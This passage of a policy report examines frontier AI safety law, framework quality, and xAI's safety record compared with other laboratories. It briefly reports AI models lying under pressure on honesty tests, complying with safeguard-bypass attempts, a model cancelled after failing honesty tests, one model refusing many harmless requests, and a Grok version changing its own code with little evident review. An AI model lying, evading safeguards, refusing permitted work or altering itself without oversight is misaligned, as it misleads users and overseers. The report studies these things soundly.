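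Affiliates' revenue counts, so a developer with little revenue of its own can still be covered if it has a rich parent company. California and New York define an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. A subsidiary of a company with $10 billion in revenue is therefore a large developer as soon as it starts a big enough run. The revenue of a minority investor without control does not count, even if that investor paid for most of the chips. New York's rule may be less clear for state-owned developers. The law limits "person" to nongovernmental bodies, so lawyers could dispute whether other companies owned by the same state are affiliates.

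New York's original test would have covered the laboratory in the table. It required compute costs above $100 million as well as 10^26 FLOP, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). At $21 million a day, a gigawatt site would pass the cost threshold in less than five days of training. The amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90% (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Legislators had also weakened California's bill before it passed. To meet opponents' concerns, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*.

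A revenue test has some practical advantages. Accountants already measure revenue, whereas a training cost depends on how a company values its chips, and small companies know in advance that they are exempt. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, including whether "large frontier developer" covers developers that are "well-resourced". A company with $38 billion of chips is clearly well-resourced, but the department can only advise, and the legislature would have to make any change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

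For now, an investor or cloud supplier can use a contract to cover what the law leaves out. The contract can require the developer to meet the duties that would apply if it had already earned $500 million, publish a framework before its first large run, and report serious test results as well as injuries. It can also set stronger penalties than the law does. A $1 million fine equals the cost of about 70 minutes of computing time on a gigawatt site, while losing the chips would stop the company from training at all.

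### Writing a framework and following it

If a contract requires only a published framework, a capable lawyer and a safety researcher could write a respectable one in a few weeks, since a dozen companies have already published theirs.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of 12 developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and their reasoning for every score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also took the best score on each criterion to see how a framework that combined the best of all 12 would do.

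| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company combined the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Many of the low scores come from vague language. Developers write that they "may consider" a pause, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

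The standard is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, and the scoring involves judgement. A low score may also reflect honest uncertainty about risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. SB 53 gives companies another reason to be vague, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and a framework that promises little is hard to break.

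A larger problem for judging a new company is that the study scored what companies had written, not what they did. A start-up could copy the best passages from all 12 frameworks and score 54%, well above Anthropic, without hiring any testers. Copying could improve governance scores the most, because a company can quickly create a risk officer and an audit committee on paper. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a new developer is ready, although a low score still shows that it has not made some basic commitments.

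Even a one-sentence promise can take months to put into practice. If a company promises to pause training when its model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, somebody has to build a network that the model has not seen in training, decide what counts as a complete attack, and try the test on weaker models to check that it can tell them apart. To use invented durations, this might take three months, and engineers might need another month to make pausing reliable and rehearse it. If the person who will lead the work first has six months of garden leave, the company can't act on the promise until ten months after publishing it. Hiring an outside testing company could remove much of the wait.

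A director can rehearse stopping a run before the test. During a small training run, the director can give the evaluator on duty a fake alarming result at 2 a.m. and time how long the company takes to stop. The drill may reveal that the incident commander's login cannot pause the cluster, or that the only engineer who knows how to restart it is asleep. Both problems are easy to fix during a small run when there is no real emergency.

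## xAI from 2023 to 2026

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, began training frontier models on its own large data centre about 18 months later. It published its first finished safety framework almost a year after that. It is the best-documented case of a young developer with frontier-scale compute, because its own documents, a stock-market filing, a lawsuit and former employees all describe the same period. The company now also calls itself SpaceXAI, since Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it.

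| Date | Compute | Safety capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Musk founds xAI in March | – |
| 2024 | xAI builds the first Colossus; Grok 3 and Grok 4 start training around September | xAI joins the Seoul safety commitments in May |
| Early 2025 | Work on Colossus 2 starts in March | Framework still a draft |
| Mid-2025 | Colossus 2 has cooling for about 200 megawatts by August | Grok 4 comes out in July without a safety report; the report and framework follow in August |
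| December 2025 | – | Three senior safety leaders announce they are leaving; xAI revises its framework |
| Early 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI in February | Sexualised-image scandal; xAI starts hiring safety staff; the last co-founders leave |
| May and June 2026 | Anthropic leases capacity; SpaceX joins the stock market | A former engineer sues; xAI replaces its framework |
| August and September 2026 | – | Much fuller safety tests for Grok 4.6; new safeguards in Grok 4.7 |

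### Building Colossus and leasing it out

SpaceX's filing gives construction times of 122 days for the first Colossus data centre in Memphis and 91 days for Colossus 2, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). The 91-day figure probably leaves out some early work. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) dates the start of the project to March 7, 2025, when xAI bought a warehouse, and reports enough cooling there for about 200 megawatts on August 22. Even by those dates, xAI did in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months.

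xAI got electricity sooner by renting gas turbines. It put many of them across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them for up to 12 months without a permit.

Training started as soon as the first site was ready. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which includes a legally required statement about training data, says that Grok 3 and Grok 4, two of the models behind xAI's Grok chatbot, both began training around September 2024.

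On February 2, 2026, SpaceX bought xAI in a share deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). By May the two Colossus sites together provided about a gigawatt.

That month xAI leased much of this capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, according to SpaceX's filing, as quoted by Willison (2026). Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get all of the first Colossus, which has more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips, while xAI continued at Colossus 2. But the filing describes access to capacity at both sites, so xAI may have kept less than Axios' account suggests.

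xAI had not been using the first site well. ActuIA reports that its operator put its effective utilisation at 11% and called this "embarrassingly low". If that figure is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieved, and each chip counts as one H100, the site could still have passed the compute threshold in California's SB 53 within seven weeks:

- 220,000 × 10^15 × 0.11 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second
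- 10^26 ÷ (2.4 × 10^19) = 4.1 million seconds, or about 48 days

At 40% utilisation it would have taken 13 days. xAI's inexperience with the cluster therefore bought its safety staff about five extra weeks.

The lease also reduced the safety capacity xAI needed, although nothing suggests that this was the reason for the lease. The effect could be short-lived, because either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Anyone assessing xAI should therefore ask whether its safety capacity would be enough for all its chips. The lease has not reduced xAI's ambitions. In May it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and its next generation of models is expected to reach "multiple trillions of parameters", according to the filing.

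### The first framework and the first breach

xAI made its first safety promises before it had much compute. It joined the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR (2025) still listed its framework as a draft the following March.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading laboratories normally publish. Nolan (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. On August 20, about six weeks after the release, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, and its finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025). Either xAI had tested the model before the release and needed six weeks to write up the results, or people used the model for six weeks before anyone had tested it properly.

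The framework set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set about biology and chemistry.
- It must be dishonest in fewer than half of the tests in MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally.

The MASK limit is very loose, even though the test is designed to provoke lies and a model that fails half of it may answer ordinary questions honestly. Both limits apply only to deployment, so neither would pause a training run. xAI also has a way around its own limits, because under the framework the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies.

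The framework set no limit for hacking. xAI relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional. That was reasonable in 2025, but it depended on someone repeating the tests with every new model.

xAI soon broke the policy. The Information reported that the company released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of the framework's terms, and that AI Lab Watch, a group that tracks laboratories' safety practices, had noticed. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the group, said xAI was "trying to do so quietly". This is some of the strongest evidence against the company, because it comes from xAI's own documents and not from anonymous sources. A young laboratory might well miss a subtle danger in a new model. But it needs little experience to follow a nine-page policy that it has just written.

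The December version kept both limits and adopted SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, two days before that law took effect. It also promised to review risks, such as a model evading oversight, before wide internal use. It made "risk owners" responsible for regular audits but did not name anyone who could stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded the company and found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. The panel called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

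### A safety team of two or three

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (The Washington Post) that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar teams. Two people told them this, and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

The figure of three covers only the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Other staff worked on product safety and model behaviour, and X, the social network that merged with xAI in 2025, had its own safety teams. A broad count like the one that gives OpenAI 200 safety staff would therefore give xAI more than three. But the narrow team is the most relevant to frontier-scale compute, and three people are too few to keep one on duty around the clock. Parmy Olson's estimate for Bloomberg is also three,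 but she may have taken the number from the Post, so her estimate does not confirm it.

Three of the senior people in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour at xAI announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. That month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could use them.

Musk answers such criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job. But two of the Post's sources said safety staff at X struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact.

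### The sexualised images

From late December 2025, Grok users generated large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, many of them by asking it to "undress" someone in a photograph. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million posts, or 41% of the total, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, used a statistical model to estimate just over three million sexualised images, or 65%. That figure also includes images of men and children, and the Center estimated that about 23,000 appeared to show children. Both estimates imply a total of around 4.5 million images, so the gap between them comes mainly from which images were counted.

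Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He acknowledged that users might sometimes trick it, and said the company fixed such bugs immediately. xAI first limited image generation to paying users. X then said it would block pictures of real people in revealing clothing where these are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that users in the United States could still make such pictures in the app.

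California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations.

None of xAI's frameworks covers this kind of harm. The August framework concentrates on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the company could have followed it fully and still had the scandal. The episode still tested parts of safety capacity that also matter for severe risks, including monitoring, a route for warnings and someone willing to switch a feature off.

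xAI did badly on all of them. Both 2025 frameworks describe Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage, because staff can watch its public replies and respond rapidly. But a post in June 2025 about Grok undressing women in photographs had more than 27 million views, and the tools became more widely available six months later. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

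### The departures and Devin Kim's lawsuit

All 11 of Musk's co-founders at xAI had reportedly left by the end of March 2026, most of them within two months. They included the heads of the pre-training and reasoning teams. Musk called some of the departures part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder. In March he wrote that xAI was "not built right the first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from its foundations.

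Two former employees gave The Verge a different explanation, according to The Decoder. One said that many staff had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and the lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk viewed safety measures as censorship. The Next Web reports other problems, including coding tools that did not work and pressure to improve the models' performance. Such well-known researchers could also get very large offers elsewhere. The departures are therefore weak evidence that the founders objected to xAI's safety record.

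The departures matter mainly because the company lost knowledge of its own models. A tester who wants to know why a model behaves oddly needs to ask the people who trained it, and by April most of the senior ones had left. The rebuilt company resembled a new organisation again, though it had the same leader and about a gigawatt of chips.

The most detailed account of an internal dispute over safety comes from the allegations in a lawsuit. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership role, sued the company and SpaceX in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, Kim says he repeatedly complained about xAI's neglect of safety. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety mechanisms he proposed and then fired him in September 2025, just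 before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

Kim has reasons to describe xAI harshly, since he wants damages and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI. Neither company had responded when Reuters published its report. If his account is accurate, xAI dismissed him within weeks of publishing a framework that promised to protect employees who reported breaches of it.

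### What changed after the scandal

The scandal led xAI to recruit for its safety team, including for a role building models that detect abuse and threats to children. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page says that the company hires safety researchers and runs safety evaluations throughout a model's development. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) covers weapons, hacking and manipulation. Most of its tests used a single agent, but customers can also use a version in which several agents work together, which may be more capable.

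In May, xAI joined Microsoft and Google in agreeing to give the government early access to its models, according to a headline in Claims Journal. xAI also publishes some of its system prompts, the standing instructions its models receive before a user types anything. This lets outsiders check part of what the company tells Grok to do. The Future of Life Institute credits xAI for this but notes that the company has not published a specification of how its models should behave.

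In July the institute's panel, which ranked xAI seventh out of nine companies, reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". It also found "gaping holes" in the company's tests, including a lack of data on whether its models could speed up AI research. For the first time since the index began, xAI had not returned the institute's survey. Without those answers, reviewers relying on public documents could have missed an existing safety team, which weakens the finding, but the finding is consistent with what the Post's sources said about 2025.

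The panel's evidence ended on June 3, and xAI published a good deal over the next four months. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, is better than its predecessors in several ways:

- xAI must evaluate a model before releasing it to the public.
- It must carry out a full assessment of severe risks at least once a year.
- Its security plans must consider insiders and state-sponsored attackers. The 2025 versions claimed only to stop thieves who did not work for a state.

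But the new framework drops both numerical limits and still does not say who decides whether a risk is acceptable. xAI's later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says that the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but readers cannot check this because the framework gives no figures for those thresholds. The risk of fines under SB 53 may explain why the framework is vague.

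The Grok 4.6 card, from August, is otherwise a great improvement on what xAI published a year earlier. Testers measured the model's hacking and biological abilities with its safeguards switched off, which shows what someone who got around them could do. xAI also gave an unrestricted version to outside evaluators, who confirmed its results on hacking. The card reports some tests on which the new model did worse than the old one:

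| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with a standard set of attempts to bypass its safeguards | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Complied with StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Lied under pressure (a modified version of MASK) | 0.67% | 1.9% |
| Complied with harmful or borderline hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Refused the most sensitive biology requests | 83.3% | 90.7% |

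A company that only wanted to look safe could have left out the second and third rows. The honesty scores are far below the old limit of 50%, but they can't be compared with it because the modified test ignores lies that a model tells while obviously playing a role.

The card also reports that Grok 4.6 never complied with a request in its child-safety tests. This does not show that xAI has fixed the problem behind the scandal, because Grok 4.6 produces only text, and the images came from a different tool.

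xAI now provides the missing data on AI research too, though it presents the data as a selling point. In one trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make itself run faster. It tested 297 ideas and submitted seven changes, three of which now run in the public chatbot. A safety team would want to know who reviewed those changes before they went live, and what would happen if a later version submitted hundreds a day.

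The best evidence of progress came from an outside company, LatchBio, which tests AI on biological work. It gave several leading models 46 dangerous tasks disguised as ordinary research, along with many harmless ones. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the harmless ones, and no other model scored above half on both. LatchBio attributes almost all the refusals to the model's own reasoning rather than a separate filter. This was the best result of any model tested, but about two in five of the dangerous tasks still got past the safeguards.

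Grok 4.7 followed in September with new safeguards. The company claims the model set records on two tests of how well models block malicious requests, one from LatchBio and one called HackerBench (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The LatchBio result deserves more weight because xAI wrote HackerBench.

Somebody must have built these safeguards and run these tests, so the panel's finding is probably out of date. xAI still has not said how many people do this work or whether any of them could delay a release that Musk wanted.

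### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX's plan to sell shares gave critics another way to pressure xAI. Before the company published its filing, a group of former AI company staff wrote to investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI, with Guidelight AI Standards, a new non-profit, as a co-author. They argued that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors valued the combined company, according to a WIRED report reproduced by the advocacy group Encode.

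SpaceX warned in its IPO filing that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage the company's reputation, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints about sexualised images. It also listed the EU's AI Act and the Californian and New York laws as risks to xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

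SpaceX's filing disclosed much less about xAI's staff. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the filing mentioned neither the co-founders' departures nor Musk's statement that he was rebuilding the company. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) notes that the filing does refer in general terms to "changes in personnel" and to the difficulty of integrating companies SpaceX has bought. SOC owns no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before. It sent its complaint on June 16, four days after SpaceX raised $75 billion from investors.

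An investor reading the filing could thus estimate the cost of the lawsuits but could not tell that the people who built xAI's models had left. Knowing about the departures is more useful for judging safety capacity. The $530 million is also small compared with the income from compute, since Anthropic's rent covers it in about 13 days.

Shareholders other than Musk have little power to demand changes. The *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, says SpaceX will be a "controlled company", meaning that one holder or group has most of the votes, and will use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules. An investor who wanted an independent safety committee at xAI would have to persuade Musk.

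### Newness or choice

xAI was two years old when most of this began, and any company of that age would have had some of the same problems. But newness can explain a failure only if the company lacked the time, people or experience to do better.

By that standard, xAI's newness explains part of its record. X's safety staff did not know whom to contact at xAI in the year the two companies merged, as Stinchcombe's theory about strangers working together would predict. The 11% utilisation suggests that xAI was also still learning to run its cluster, since its leaders clearly wanted fast training. Experienced safety staff are also scarce, and many would have had to leave a competitor and wait out their notice.

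xAI could have afforded the 27-person minimum roster described earlier. In 2025 it spent $6.4 billion more than it earned. At $1 million per person per year, the roster would have added about 0.4% to that shortfall.

A shortage of experienced colleagues to train newcomers does not explain why the team stayed small either. A team of three in January 2025 could have grown to 12 by the end of the year under the strict version of Penrose's limit, in which the number of experienced staff can at most double every six months. The Post's sources say the team had two or three people for most of that year. This does not prove that nobody tried to expand it, because resignations or failed searches could have kept it small.

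xAI's change to its rules on sexual content is better evidence of a choice, because inexperience can explain a missing safeguard, but xAI removed one it already had. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI first told staff on several teams to skip sexual material, to avoid teaching the chatbot to make it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped this rule, and one employee heard that it was fine to label AI-made nude pictures of people.

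The company also had a commercial motive. According to two of the Post's sources, Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Downloads of the Grok app rose 72% in the first weeks of January 2026, during the scandal.

The improvement in 2026 also suggests that inexperience was not the main problem. If it had been, losing so many senior people should have slowed safety work. xAI lost its remaining co-founders between the scandal and the publication of the Grok 4.6 card about seven months later, yet it did more safety work once regulators, courts and prospective shareholders were watching. Better AI tools and SpaceX's resources may also have helped, but xAI could already have afforded a larger team and outside testers in 2025.

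Kim's lawsuit makes it less clear whose choice it was. He says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those instructions, while a former employee told The Verge that Musk himself pushed for fewer restrictions. Both could be true if Musk wanted tests for weapons and hacking but few limits on what Grok would say or draw. If Kim is right, Musk's support for testing was not enough, because nobody else had the authority to overrule Ba. Internal messages from 2025 could settle much of this if the case goes to trial.

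On present evidence, leadership's choices explain more of xAI's record in 2025 than the company's age does. This is clearest for the images, which xAI had been warned about, and the broken policy, which it had written itself. It is less certain for the small safety team, since nobody outside the company knows how hard xAI tried to hire. Laboratories of a similar age with different leaders provide a better test of why the team was small.

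## Other young and rebuilt laboratories compared

DeepSeek and Mistral were founded in 2023, like xAI, but the three companies have different leaders, home countries and aims. All three got failing grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic, which got the highest score, was only five years old, so youth alone probably does not explain the failing grades.

### How the index grades companies

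The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies, mainly for the strength of their models, and gathered evidence on 37 indicators. The indicators cover six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public, and the rest came from a 35-question survey of the companies.

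Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each covered the areas closest to their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. On the grading scale, 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and anything below 0.7 fails.

| Company | Founded | Answered the survey | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Yes | 2.66 |
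| OpenAI | 2015 | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | 2013 (AI laboratory), rebuilt 2025 | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | 2023 | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 2023 | No | 0.33 |

Companies seldom reveal how they protect their model weights, so the index does not grade that protection. A company with excellent security could get the same score as one with almost none. The institute also had to take companies' own statements as true. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

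### Age and scores

The three youngest companies have the three lowest scores. If age were unrelated to score, this would happen once in 84 times. But patterns like this are easy to find after seeing the results, and the link across the whole table is weak. The correlation between age and score is 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only nine companies, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about a third of the time. The result also depends heavily on Anthropic, since leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.65.

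The ranking also depends on which areas count. The areas closest to safety capacity are risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. xAI's letter grades in those three average 0.57, ahead of Alibaba Cloud's 0.47 and Z.ai's 0.23. xAI ranked below both overall because it failed on current harms, where reviewers cited its sexualised images. DeepSeek and Mistral failed all three areas, so they rank at the bottom either way.

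Comparing companies at the same age makes youth look less important. When the first index came out in November 2024, Anthropic was less than four years old and already ranked first. When xAI failed in July 2026, it was only about six months younger than Anthropic had been in November 2024.

### Other explanations for the scores

Whether a company answered the survey predicts its score better than its age does. The five companies that answered took the top five places and averaged 1.83, while the other four averaged 0.58. All three companies founded in 2023 were among the four that did not answer, so the scores cannot be used to separate the effects of being young and not answering.

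In the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta was the only American company that did not answer the survey, and it came sixth while xAI came fourth, according to Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*. By July, Meta had answered and risen to fourth, while xAI had not answered and had fallen to seventh. Some of that change probably comes from the survey itself, because completing it is one of the 37 indicators and a company can use it to get credit for policies that it has not published. But xAI's image scandal also came between the two editions, and a company with little safety work to describe has less reason to complete the survey.

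The index also counts openness as a form of safety. Information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score, so a secretive company would lose marks even if it had good testers. Some of this is reasonable, since outsiders cannot rely on tests that only the company has seen. It is harder to justify the indicator for endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, for which the institute itself had recruited signatories. Endorsing the statement is a political position and does not show whether a company can test its own models.

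National rules affect what companies publish. Chinese law requires AI companies to file details of their algorithms, assess security before launch and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 5% of turnover. China has no binding national rule on frontier risks. A company that deals mainly with a regulator has less reason to publish a voluntary framework, so the institute gave its reviewers a guide to the Chinese rules. Regulation still cannot explain why DeepSeek scored about half as much as Z.ai under the same laws, or why Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI rules.

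Founders' aims fit the ranking better. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because of concerns about safety, while the index's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risks. This reasoning can become circular if we infer founders' aims from how their companies turned out. Aims are useful for prediction only if someone records them early, and a founder raising money from safety-minded investors has a reason to exaggerate them.

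Nine companies are too few to settle any of this, and they are not a random sample. The institute chose companies with capable models, which excludes young companies still waiting for their chips. The individual histories are more informative.

### Anthropic: five years to a gigawatt

Anthropic had years to build its safety capacity before it had anything like a gigawatt.

| Date | Approximate age | Event |
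|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 year | Develops an early version of Claude but does not release it |
| March 2023 | 2 years | Releases Claude to the public |
| September 2023 | 2½ years | Publishes its safety framework; Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion |
| May 2025 | 4 years | Applies its stricter security standard for the first time |
| October 2025 | Almost 5 years | Announces a deal with Google for over a gigawatt of chips, due in 2026 |

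The framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first of its kind. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and listed the protections each level required. Anthropic first applied the third level's protections to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or similar weapons. These protections included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Shortly beforehand, Anthropic had narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders.

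So even a company with safety-minded founders took about two and a half years to publish a framework, and another 20 months to first apply the stricter protections. It did not need all of that time, because it was not working as fast as it could and its early models did not require the third level. But it had a model in 2022 and did not publish a framework until the following year, so it probably had a capacity lag too.

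Anthropic had two advantages. Many of its founders had already worked together at OpenAI, which spared them some of the slow learning that Penrose described. It also started with a small amount of compute, and now spends on computing power at about 90 times its 2023 rate, based on Epoch AI's figures. Thinking Machines Lab plans to start deploying its gigawatt in early 2027, when it will be about two years old. A founder who cites Anthropic as proof that a young company can manage frontier-scale compute should have to explain how to do five years of preparation in two.

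The highest score in the index is only a C+. Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its detail but found that no independent party had audited its tests. They gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety.

### OpenAI: a promise of 20%

OpenAI was more than seven years old when it set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in July 2023. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

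The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing power, not a fixed share. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year, that amount would have fallen to about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two.

About half a dozen people told Fortune in May 2024 that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October. A third group, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 until February 2026.

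Inexperience does not explain any of this, since OpenAI was older than most companies in the index. It also had plenty of compute by the standards of the time, but the safety team lost the competition for chips inside the company. A safety team at a new developer could likewise have a generous budget on paper and still wait weeks for a place on the cluster. An outsider should ask how many chip-hours the safety team used last month and compare the answer with the company's total.

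OpenAI could still test its models after the reorganisations. It now matches Anthropic's grade for risk assessment in the index, and reviewers singled it out for the breadth of its tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its safety framework. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

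Four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the launch mentioned earlier, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) reports that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had been due in October and failed tests that included honesty.

Cancelling a launch the month before it was due is expensive, so it is better evidence of safety capacity than any announcement of a new team. The cancellation is compatible with the Superalignment episode, because tests before a launch take a small share of a company's chips for a few weeks, while the Superalignment team wanted a large share for years, for research that might never have helped a product.

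### Meta: a laboratory rebuilt in a year

Meta has had an AI laboratory since 2013, but it rebuilt its AI work in mid-2025 after its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also made very large pay offers to recruit researchers from competitors. By the definition used here, the division was a new organisation, and it had frontier-scale compute from its first day.

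The new division soon produced strong models. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* judged that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI's Grok 4.5, both released in the same week of July 2026, were just months behind the frontier.

Meta's score on the index rose after it rebuilt its laboratory, which is evidence against the idea that rebuilding usually damages safety work. The index's reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed framework, more internal and external tests, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws that could lead to catastrophe. They also noted that the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after the change of leadership.

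Meta rose from sixth to fourth by improving its grade only from a D to a D+. That was enough to pass two companies because Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all had a D in December. Some of the improvement may have come from answering the survey. Reviewers still criticised Meta's work on chemical and biological risks, and its enforcement of an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

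Safety should also have been easier for Meta's rebuilt laboratory than for a start-up. Wang's division could draw on Meta's security engineers, lawyers and investigators, who already knew the company's systems, whereas a start-up has to recruit such people itself. The division also inherited the framework that Meta had published in February 2025. Meta's record is therefore more relevant to a new laboratory inside a large company than to an independent one. However, xAI had some of the same advantages after its merger with X and made little use of them at first.

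### DeepSeek and Mistral: strong models and few published safeguards

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023. In January 2025, when it was about 18 months old, it released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download the weights. By June 2026 it still had not published a safety framework or whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute. It had, however, published some safety results for R1 in 2025, with a paper in Nature.

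A low score based on missing documents could be unfair to a company that does good work quietly, and tests of the models themselves help to check this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares nine models, including DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, V4 Pro scored 80.6%, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its results on safety were mixed:

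| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Inkling | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| FORTRESS, adversarial (requests written to get past safeguards) | 36.0% | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| FORTRESS, benign (harmless requests on similar subjects) | 98.5% | 95.9% | 55.1% |

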